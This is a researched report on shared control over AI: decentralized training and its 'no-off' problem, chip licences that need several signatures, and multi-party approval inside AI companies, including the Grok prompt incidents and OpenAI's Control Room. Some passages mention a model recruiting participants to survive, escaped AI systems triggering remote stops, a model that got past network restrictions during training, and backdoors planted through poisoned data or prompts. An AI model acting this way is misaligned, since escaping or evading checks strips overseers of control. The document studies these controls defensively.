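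Other projects divide the layers. Pluralis reports training a model with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world. *Orion-100B* describes a model with 100 billion weights cut into 16 pieces, each of which ran on three GPUs. The paper is by Cruz, whose company, Macrocosmos, builds such a system.

| Run | Weights | Training text | Each participant held | Who could take part |
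|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | The whole model | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | The whole model | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | The whole model | Anyone, normally with eight or more B200 GPUs |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | One of 16 pieces | Not yet open to outsiders |

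Orion has the most weights in the table but is far from a finished model, as Macrocosmos stopped training it after about two days to save money. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, its training used about 1/700 as much computing as Covenant-72B's. Cruz presents it as proof that the system works at that size, and reports about 65 per cent of the training speed of an equivalent data centre. 0G Labs (2026), which builds a blockchain for AI, claims in a press release to have trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025. It says it began training the model again in public in March 2026.

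Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama-2-70B. This is a respectable result for a scattered network, but Llama 2 dates from 2023. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs over the internet before Covenant used about 1,000 times less computing than leading models such as Grok 4. Those runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. Epoch AI still doubts that they will catch up this decade, because people would have to supply the machines. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a much larger run on the network that produced Covenant-72B.

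Dividing the work of training a model does not necessarily divide control over it. Google DeepMind (2026) has developed a way to train one model across distant machines over ordinary internet bandwidth, and a company that owns all the machines can use this method without asking anyone. In Covenant-72B the participants were independent, but Lidin and colleagues chose the data and the model's design and adjusted the settings during training. A validator program selected which contributions to include by testing whether each one reduced the model's errors. Every participant could copy the complete weights, which the developers later published anyway. This is the opposite of shared control, because many people can use and alter the model alone.

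### The dispute over an off switch

Advocates of divided networks want to prevent a few companies from owning the most capable models. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes that participants earn part-ownership of a model in proportion to the computing they contribute. Users would need credentials from these owners, and nobody could extract the weights. Long argues that payment could attract enormous resources, as it has in Bitcoin mining, which used about 17 gigawatts in 2022. The 350,000 advanced GPUs that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw about 0.24 gigawatts. Small countries could join a shared model instead of depending on a foreign company.

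Long also expects such models to be safer in some respects. The training data and methods would be public, which would make a secret loyalty harder to hide. No one person could remove the safeguards, because any change would need to go through the network's joint decision process. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece, suggests that a network of independent contributors could eventually beat both the United States and China.

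These arguments have gaps. If ownership follows computing power, a large cloud company could gain the most control. Several participants could also have the same owner without others knowing, which would concentrate control. Publishing the training data does not reveal everything a model has learned from it, and participants could still send false results. Long wrote in 2024 that there was no effective way to prove that someone had done a large model's calculations correctly. He suggested that participants put down a deposit, which they would lose if a spot check caught them cheating.

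However, if nobody controls a network, there may be nobody who can correct or stop it. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of his own proposal. A company's leaders can order staff to cut the power to a data centre, but a model split across many machines keeps running as long as the remaining machines hold all its pieces. Participants who earn money from the model have a reason to stay, and if some leave, the income attracts others. A model that could influence people might also recruit new participants itself.

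Outsiders could try to ruin a dangerous training run by joining it and submitting bad updates. Long points out that this works only if the network checks contributions imperfectly, so better protection against sabotage also removes this way of stopping a dangerous run. If the checks were nearly perfect, the only option left might be to physically disrupt the communication lines.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that making the weights impossible to extract also prevents people from inspecting or disabling them, and that it could help someone host a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They recommend that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behaviour together, but the method does not force anyone to act on a warning. Training over the internet also limits how much government regulation can cover, although models trained this way are still well behind the leading ones.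 According to Epoch AI, many proposals for regulating AI are based on the assumption that training takes place in a few large data centres that officials can find.

Both sides describe a model that no single owner controls, but such a model may be controlled jointly or by nobody. Under a three-of-five rule, three of five named organisations must agree before the model runs, so any three can stop it by refusing. In an open network, the participants are interchangeable. If one objects and switches off its machine, the network reassigns its piece of the model to another participant, and the model keeps running without its agreement.

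Whether a model survives when participants leave in protest depends heavily on the number of spare copies. Suppose a model is split into 16 pieces, three machines hold each piece, and every machine has an independent 50 per cent chance of leaving. The chance that all 16 pieces survive is (1 − 0.5³)¹⁶, or about 12 per cent. With 20 machines per piece, the model is practically certain to survive, even before any newcomers arrive. The spare copies that protect an open network from breakdowns therefore also make it harder for participants to stop the model by leaving.

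A group that wants shared control can assign each piece of the network to a named organisation and let each organisation run spare machines only for its own piece. If an evaluator held some of the layers, a broken computer there would not interrupt the service, but nobody else could take over those layers. If the model needs every organisation's piece to run, the evaluator could stop it by switching off its own machines. The evaluator could also do this for a bad reason, and the others would then have to retrain the missing layers or do without the model.

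## Chips that need several signatures to run

An evaluator that holds some of a model's layers can stop that model, but the developer can still train the next one alone. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, so several researchers have proposed building shared control into the chips. A chip would run only with a valid licence, which is a short digital message signed by several key holders.

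### How a licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a simple version of this idea, which earlier researchers had called offline licensing. Suppose the cloud operator from the earlier example owns the chips, and the evaluator, the regulator and the foundation sign the licences. One variant of the design would go as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. It then draws a random number and issues a request containing that number and its own identity number.
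2. The operator forwards the request to the three signers, with any information they want about the chip's owner and purpose.
3. The signers who agree sign a licence that names the chip, repeats the random number and states a quota of computing. They can sign separately or produce one threshold signature.
4. The chip checks the licence against the signers' public keys, which are stored in its firmware.
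5. It adds the quota to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down with each clock cycle, the basic tick of a processor.
6. At zero, the chip halts and issues a new request.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An AI chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed, would use them up in just under a week.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence or collecting new ones in advance. Petrie's main version uses serial numbers instead, and the chip accepts only a number higher than any it has used before. The owner can then load several licences at once, which suits chips with no internet connection but also allows stockpiling. Before issuing more licences, the signers could require an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

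The chip must record the serial numbers in memory that its owner cannot rewrite, such as tiny fuses that cannot be restored once burned. The chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If each weekly licence burned one, 100 fuses would last less than two years.

A quota limits how long a chip can run, but not when. An owner could stockpile a licence and load it months later. To enforce an expiry date as well, the chip needs an internal clock that its owner cannot slow down or reset.

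### Stopping by default

Instead of issuing licences that the chips need to run, the signers could have an off switch, a command that tells the chips to stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider this unreliable because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command. Blocking a licence would not keep the chip running, because the chip stops without one.

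If the signers lose their keys or cannot agree, chips with an off switch keep running, while chips that need a licence stop. Stopping is safer if the danger comes from the AI system, but it also interrupts useful work whenever too few signers are available.

Suppose each of the three signers is available in 99 per cent of weeks, independently of the others, and every licence lasts a week. If all three must sign, the chance of a lock-out in any week is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 per cent, which comes to about 1.5 weeks a year. If two signatures are enough, a lock-out requires at least two absences. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or 0.03 per cent, about one week in 65 years.

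| Rule | Accidental stops | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Longest wait before they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3, one-week licences | 1.5 weeks a year | One | One week |
| 2 of 3, one-week licences | Once in 65 years | Two | One week |
| 3 of 3, two-week licences renewed weekly | About once in 22 years | One | Two weeks |

The arrangement in the last row keeps each signer's veto and avoids most accidental stops, because the chips stop only after two failed renewals in a row. This also makes the response to an emergency slower. The calculation assumes that a signer's absences in different weeks are independent. But a signer missing because of a war or a budget dispute will probably still be missing a week later, so real lock-outs would be more common and last longer.

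### What current chips can already do

Several of the necessary parts exist because manufacturers already needed them to protect their firmware and their customers' data.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Firmware that needs the manufacturer's signature and cannot return to an older version | Present in Nvidia's H100 |
| Attestation of the chip and its software | Present in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips |
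| A count of clock cycles | Possible on all AI chips |
| Protected memory for used licences | Implied by the H100's documentation, but the spare space is unknown |
| Firmware that checks licences and halts the chip | A 2024 design |
| A separate processor that checks workloads, inside a tamper-proof case | A 2025 design |

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a team could write a first version of the licensing firmware in three months and a sturdier one in six. The firmware might reach new chips and chips already sold within a year, while a more secure hardware version would take two to four years. He thought the task was probably simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to its chips in 2021, because the chip would not have to detect what it was computing.

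The firmware approach has a serious gap as a form of shared control, because the manufacturer could overrule the organisations that sign the licences. The manufacturer signs the firmware, which contains those organisations' public keys, so it could replace the keys or remove the licence check. An employee who gained access to the manufacturer's signing key could do the same. To close this gap, several parties must also sign any change to the firmware.

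### Who may change the rules

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, and all data entering or leaving would pass through that processor. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the case should be able to disable the AI chip permanently before an attacker could bypass the rules.

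Because the guarantee processor has access to the data, it can apply finer rules than a quota of clock cycles. It could require a licence only for training runs above a certain size. The processors would exchange signed records so that a large run could not be disguised as thousands of small ones. A developer might still train several smaller networks separately and combine them afterwards. Petrie and colleagues expect the result to be weaker than a single large network, and suggest lowering the size limit to compensate.

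The rules would be part of the guarantee processor's firmware, so whoever signs its updates would make the rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend giving this power to a small group of "approvers", probably major states or groups of states. All of them would have to sign any change. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, and the device would lock if its owner had not installed a newer one. This would prevent owners from avoiding new restrictions by keeping the old firmware.

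Expiry also gives each approver a way to hold the others to ransom, because refusing to sign would eventually stop everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. The size of that group is difficult to choose:

- If one approver can extend the rules alone, it could publicly sign a stricter set and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres.
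- If extension takes a majority of three approvers, any two could threaten to withhold it and make demands of the third.

Attesting each chip's firmware version would expose most secret extensions, but a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Another remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a flexHEG device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. How to build such a device is an open question.

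Requiring only k of n approvers to agree, rather than all of them, could make it easier to respond to a new danger. But a state with too few votes to block a change could then face rules that target it, such as a limit on the type of chip it mainly uses. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. If they get one, the most risk-tolerant approver would decide how strict the rules could be.

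### Approving a chip, a training run or a week

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses chips that would start a large job only after all the required parties had signed that specific job. A quota, by contrast, lets the owner compute anything. The signers might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and say that only extreme circumstances might justify it.

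Signers who approve each run can consider its size, purpose and planned safety tests, but they need information that the developer may regard as a trade secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might use one to prove that a run stays below an agreed size without disclosing its design.

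They compare the arrangement to permissive action links, the security systems on nuclear weapons that require several authorised people to unlock a weapon. These links show that governments will accept shared control over a sufficiently dangerous technology. The comparison is weaker in practice, because a government installs the links on its own weapons to restrain thieves and its own staff, and hopes never to unlock one for use. A chip licence has to restrain the chip's owner, who keeps it on site and wants to use it every day. Tampering and accidental stops are therefore much bigger problems for chips.

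In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed that industrial AI chips should need weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one without military ties, to keep running. The signatures would not be specific to any device, so the bodies could not authorise one chip without authorising all the others. Buterin prefers to make people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause, and proposed the signatures in case liability proved insufficient. He would then want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years, to give people time to prepare.

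| Proposal | What the signers approve | Who signs | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie | A quota for one chip | One regulator, or for example two of three | Stops that chip when its quota runs out |
| Sastry and colleagues | One large job | All the required parties | Prevents that job from starting |
| Aarne and Petrie | New rules for all chips | All approvers, though fewer can extend old rules | Keeps the old rules, or stops all chips if nobody extends them |
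| Buterin | Another week for all industrial chips | Three of three international bodies | Stops all of them within a week |

The proposals differ most in how precisely signers can target particular chips. If each chip needs its own licence, signers can cut off a smuggler, but they could also deny licences to one company while granting them to its rival. Buterin's proposal uses the same public signature for every chip, which makes such favouritism impossible and would make it hard to exempt armies. But a smuggled chip could use that signature too, and a signer worried about one company's training run could stop it only by also stopping the chips used by hospitals and universities. The shared signature is therefore suited to a worldwide emergency but of little use for anything smaller.

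### Keeping weights inside approved chips

Chips can also restrict where a finished model goes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists "model locking" among the hardware controls that could support a pause in AI development. In the version that Petrie and colleagues describe, the guarantee processor releases weights only in encrypted form, and only certain other flexHEG devices can decrypt them. Those devices could block the model from running without agreed safeguards, and could record every device that had received the weights.

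As with enclaves, training a model entirely on such chips would leave the developer without a readable copy. The key holders could then require several signatures to add any device to the approved list.

Locking can protect the recipient too. A developer could send a model to chips in another country, and that country could use the model privately but not copy or alter it. Petrie and colleagues suggest making this access irrevocable, unlike a lease with an off-switch. But neither side could withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

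### Objections and replies

Sastry and colleagues warn that requiring several signatures gives enormous power to everyone who can refuse to sign. In planning systems, they note, well-meant vetoes have blocked useful projects, including some that served the purpose the vetoes were created for. Aarne and Petrie's main protection is to let a smaller group extend existing rules. Another is to accept a licence from any one of several major states, so a device would stop only if all of them refused. That removes the individual veto, but a state could then keep its own chips running even if the others objected.

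A further safeguard is a "baseline" set of rules that lets small groups of chips run even without a current licence. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. Early versions would probably lack it, because no one could force owners to update the baseline, so any loophole in it might be permanent.

**Existing chips.** A mechanism built into new hardware doesn't affect the chips already in data centres. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and every new chip has the mechanism from now on. Older chips would still make up 10 per cent of the total after 3.3 years and 1 per cent after 6.6 years. Buterin's pause would therefore take 3.3 years to be able to cut computing power by 90 per cent, the low end of his target range, and 6.6 years to reach 99 per cent, the high end. Petrie proposes a firmware update for chips already sold, which governments could require or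 make a condition of buying more chips. Aarne and Petrie propose registering the remaining older chips so that nobody could secretly gather them into a large data centre.

Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs. Buterin accepts that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today, and he presents his scheme only as a way to gain time.

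Firmware licences are vulnerable to physical tampering. Petrie argues that attacks requiring delicate work on each chip would be hard to repeat on the thousands of chips needed for a large training run. This argument does not apply to model locking, because a thief who breaks into one device may get the whole model. Current protections are also too weak for an international agreement. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers them probably good enough for commercial models but notes that their designers did not plan for attacks by great powers.

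Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each build a guarantee processor and that every device contain both and lock if their outputs differ. A hidden weakness in one processor would then not be enough to defeat the device. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if there were just one.

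A state that found a way round the rules might break the agreement to win a race for stronger AI. Aarne and Petrie model this choice by giving continued cooperation a value of 1, and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. Breaking the agreement first is then worth W × (1 − D) × p, where W is the value of winning, D is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins. With W at 1.5 and D at 10 per cent, breaking the agreement is worth more than cooperating only if p is above 74 per cent. With W at 2, that threshold falls to 56 per cent. The result depends heavily on W, which nobody can measure. Rules enforced by the chips could also give a successful cheat a longer lead, because the other side would need time to unlock its own chips.

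**Malicious stops.** A mechanism that can stop chips remotely is an attractive target. Sastry and colleagues mention that attackers, including hackers and AI systems that have escaped human control, might use it to disable computing infrastructure. Requiring several signatures does little to prevent this, because an attacker can stop the chips by keeping enough signers offline. Spare signers and longer licences are the defences, as they are for accidental absences. Petrie and colleagues also keep the circuit that responds to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

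**Economic cost.** Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the digital economy accounts for about 10 per cent of American output, and note that it grew partly because most computing requires no permission. They recommend limiting any controls to industrial-scale AI chips. Petrie expects owners to automate most licence requests, and argues that manufacturers might gain customers whom export rules currently exclude. Buterin thinks the mere ability to pause would do developers little harm. The weekly signature itself probably would do little harm, but with three required signers and the availability assumed above, the world would lose about 3 per cent of its industrial AI computing each year to accidental stops.

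### Chip-security legislation in late 2026

American lawmakers have taken up a narrower problem, the smuggling of advanced chips to China. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The committee's version required neither location tracking nor a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), and it let the Commerce Department waive some rules if they harmed American competitiveness.

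The bill instead requires a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips and lets the department choose among several kinds, including periodic inspections at the customer's site. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, reasonably objects that inspections should be unannounced, since a smuggler could otherwise prepare.

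The most demanding option is a location check in which the chip answers a signal from a server at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer. The check also requires proof of which chip replied, so anyone who extracts the chip's secret identity key can defeat it.

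In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits.

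Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century. Fleet Intelligence and the act both deal with where chips are, and neither requires several parties to consent before a chip can run. The act would let one government department choose the mechanism, and it would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

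## Approval by several people inside an AI company

Multi-party authorisation is a simpler form of shared control than chip licences, which would need new firmware or hardware and probably new laws. An AI company can introduce it by itself, using software that blocks a sensitive action until more than one person has approved it. The approvers usually all work for the same company, so the method is most useful against a dishonest employee, a stolen password or an honest mistake.

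### From request to permission

Many companies have written rules that two people must agree to a sensitive step, but such rules depend on everyone obeying them. With multi-party authorisation, software enforces the rule:

1. An engineer files a request that names the exact action, for example copying one version of a model to one test machine for four hours.
2. The approval service confirms the engineer's identity and finds a colleague who is qualified to judge the request. The engineer can't approve it.
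3. The colleague reads the request and approves or refuses it, using a separate login.
4. If the colleague approves, the service issues a signed permission that covers only this action and soon expires.
5. The storage system checks the permission before it releases the file.
6. The service logs the request, both identities and the time.

Each approval must be specific and have a time limit. A vague approval for "access to the weights" would let an engineer copy them anywhere, and a thief could use a permission that never expired months later. The storage system must also prevent administrators from logging in directly, since that would let them bypass the approval process.

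Requiring a second person's approval gives more protection if the service picks the approver at random than if the engineer chooses. Suppose 200 engineers can each read the weights alone, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being disloyal. The chance that at least one is disloyal is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If each engineer needs a second person's approval but can choose that person, a disloyal engineer will look for an accomplice or a careless friend. If the service picks the approver at random, the disloyal engineer has about a 1 per cent chance of getting another disloyal colleague, and an honest approver may report the attempt.

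The same procedure suits other actions, with different details:

| Action | What the request names | Possible approver | What enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | Model version, destination and purpose | A security engineer from another team | The storage system |
| Changing a system prompt | The complete new text | A member of the safety team | The live servers, which load only approved text |
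| Starting a training run | Code, data, size and planned tests | A safety lead who does not manage the run | The program that assigns chips to jobs |
| Using a model without safeguards | User, task, isolated environment and end date | Someone with no stake in the test result | The service that runs the model |

An approver can read a new system prompt in minutes, but a training run is much harder to judge because its effects depend on more data than anyone could read.

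### Insiders who tamper with training

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) examines how attackers could secretly change a model to weaken it or make it serve their own ends. It considers foreign states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely ones, and notes that a state may recruit an insider. Engineers who work on training have direct access to the data and weights, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's.

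Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party authorisation for deploying a new model, changing a training dataset, and updating the filters that remove harmful data. Before a model is deployed, someone should also verify independently that it matches the approved version. Otherwise an insider could train a poisoned copy and swap it in after the approval. The company can detect a swap by regularly comparing the running model's hash with that of the approved one. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that a malicious system prompt could contain the password that activates a hidden behaviour, so controlling prompts also helps protect the model.

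Hashes help little during training because the weights change at every step, leaving no fixed version to compare them with. The approver therefore has to judge the code and data in advance. Reading a sample of the data would almost certainly miss a small set of malicious documents. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 malicious documents, averaging about 1,150 tokens each, were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion weights. If a larger model's training text had 100 trillion tokens in documents of that length, and 250 of them were malicious, an approver who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1 in 35,000 chance of seeing even one malicious document.

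An approver can more usefully check where the data came from, who has changed it and whether each change had its own approval. This requires records that the requester cannot alter. The company could also divide knowledge of its data filters between teams, so that no single insider knows how to get past all of them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that dividing knowledge slows work and concentrates power in the few people who still understand the whole system. It may also leave approvers knowing too little to judge a request.

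### The Grok incidents

The best-known failures of internal approval involved a system prompt, the easiest part of an AI system to review. In February 2025, users asked xAI's chatbot Grok to show its instructions and found a line instructing it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it, believing it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

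On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects. xAI said in a statement the next day that someone had modified the account's prompt without authorisation at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies and values. The person had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes. The statement did not name the person or explain how they had bypassed the review.

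xAI promised three changes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers at all hours. It has since published prompts, but a text on GitHub does not prove that the live servers use it or that a second person approved it.

The employee could not have acted alone in February if live servers had loaded only prompts approved by a second person. That person might still have approved the change, particularly if both thought it would please the company's owner. The change came to light because xAI had chosen not to hide its prompts from users.

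The May incident shows why a review process needs technical enforcement. If the servers had rejected any prompt without a valid approval signature, the person who bypassed the review would also have had to forge a signature or change the servers' software. Publishing prompts and monitoring answers can expose an unapproved prompt, but only after users have begun to see its effects.

Neither remedy would necessarily have prevented the next failure, in July 2025, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had been live for 16 hours and had brought outdated instructions back into use. It did not describe the update as unauthorised. Two people can approve a harmful change if neither foresees the harm, so a company also needs to test changes before they go live.

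### What developers say they require

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its safeguards for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. It listed more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights. The safeguards were aimed mainly at criminals and other attackers without a state's resources. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic did not promise that two-party authorisation would stop them.

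In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a company have structured safety documents before it continues any advanced run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A safety case is a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI says it aspires to safety cases to the standard of those in aviation or nuclear power.

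OpenAI recommends that several senior managers review each case and that any of them be able to veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. The reviewers would include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers who lead a run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should take this into account. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time. OpenAI said it had begun to follow these recommendations and expected to revise them.

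If three managers must all agree to a run, the system works like a three-of-three threshold, and an absent manager can delay the run. The head of research might want the run to go ahead, but the head of safety can still veto it, which is a stronger power than the right to give advice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

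In November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that lets research jobs run only if they are linked to an approved safety case. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), the requirement covers every research job in which a model acts as an agent, meaning that it carries out tasks by itself. Control Room gives each job an identity number, which the job sends with every request for output from a model. The software that runs the model then checks whether the job still has permission.

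If a researcher or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room denies the job's later requests. OpenAI placed this check in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because that software stores recent answers instead of checking with Control Room every time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a job's other programs may keep running after a stop. They get no more output from the model.

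Control Room starts a job only if someone has approved its safety case, but stopping a job does not require several managers to agree. This difference is sensible because a wrong stop usually does less harm than a wrong start. However, if Control Room fails, it blocks all research jobs that use models. OpenAI accepted this risk so that an attacker could not get around the checks by disabling the service.

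OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Training environments for advanced models no longer have live internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Once a model is in internal use, employees can give it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. Each grant of access increases what the model can do, so approval to train a model should not also count as approval to connect it to all of these.

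OpenAI's security rules for model weights also include multi-party approval for sensitive actions, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The summary does not list those actions, so it is unclear whether editing a system prompt or using a model without safeguards would need a second person's approval.

### Security Level 3

A common standard would make such promises easier to compare. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 security controls to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND expects developers can introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. Level 3 is the middle of five levels defined in an earlier report by RAND and the security company Irregular. Irregular's *Securing AI Model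 Weights* explains that the earlier report matched its levels to attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states.

RAND adapted the 262 controls from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, which includes an optional control called dual authorisation. Under this control, a system carries out certain commands only after two authorised people approve them. Each organisation chooses the commands, so a developer could require two people to approve copying weights but let one person change system prompts. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the approvers to reduce collusion, and to consider the danger of requiring two people when an emergency needs an immediate response.

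RAND's proposal is voluntary and addresses the theft of weights. An employee can change a prompt or poison training data without stealing anything, so a company could protect its weights well and still be vulnerable to the tampering that Banerjee and Aarne describe.

### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders have mostly assessed what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that the promises of 12 companies were often too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do. It scored each company's published safety framework against 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

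Many of the frameworks did not make clear who made the final decision or could veto it. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of a senior risk officer. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's documents may not match its practice, so the scores do not establish whether anyone checks requests.

There is less evidence about practice. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and has not disclosed how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to some of its models, code and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their assignments, which cover the models' behaviour and the quality of OpenAI's tests and monitoring. None is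 specifically an audit of who approved what. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An outsider might learn from those messages that people routinely skip a check.

A company's own promises can have legal force. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its published framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A rule that two named officers must approve every release would be much easier to enforce than a promise of "appropriate" review.

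### The time approvals take

Developers have published little about how much time and computing approvals take. Banerjee and Aarne write that many of the controls they recommend impose "significant productivity taxes" that discourage companies from adopting them, but give no figures. OpenAI concedes that its safety cases slow releases, according to IT之家. It also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got past network restrictions in September 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for OpenAI's safety monitoring at 20 per cent. The 11 days and the 20 per cent reflect incident response and monitoring, and approvals could take much less time and computing.

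Ordinary software is a better comparison, because many companies require a second engineer to approve each code change. Sadowski and colleagues, in *Modern Code Review* (2018), found that the whole review took a median of less than four hours at Google, and that engineers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing. A safety case for a large training run would take much longer to read than a typical code change, but a company starts far fewer such runs.

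The number of requests matters as much as the time each one takes. If 1,000 researchers each made two requests a day and each request took five minutes to check, the company would need about 21 people checking requests for eight hours a day. It could approve low-risk actions in advance and have people check only the few that could do lasting harm, such as copying the weights or removing a model's safeguards.

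Without such limits, approvers may start to approve requests without reading them. Suppose an approver properly reads one request in three and spots nine in ten of the harmful requests they read. The approver then stops only 30 per cent of harmful requests. A second approver with the same habits would raise that to 51 per cent if the two acted independently. The improvement would be smaller if each assumed that the other had read the request.

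A company can test whether approvers read requests carefully by planting false ones that they should refuse. If approvers let through six of 20 planted requests, the company has direct evidence that its approvals are unreliable. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar test for data filters, planting known malicious samples and checking whether the filters catch them. Approvers who know about the tests also have a reason to keep reading carefully. Making managers answer for incidents in their performance reviews, as OpenAI proposes, would give them another reason to do so.

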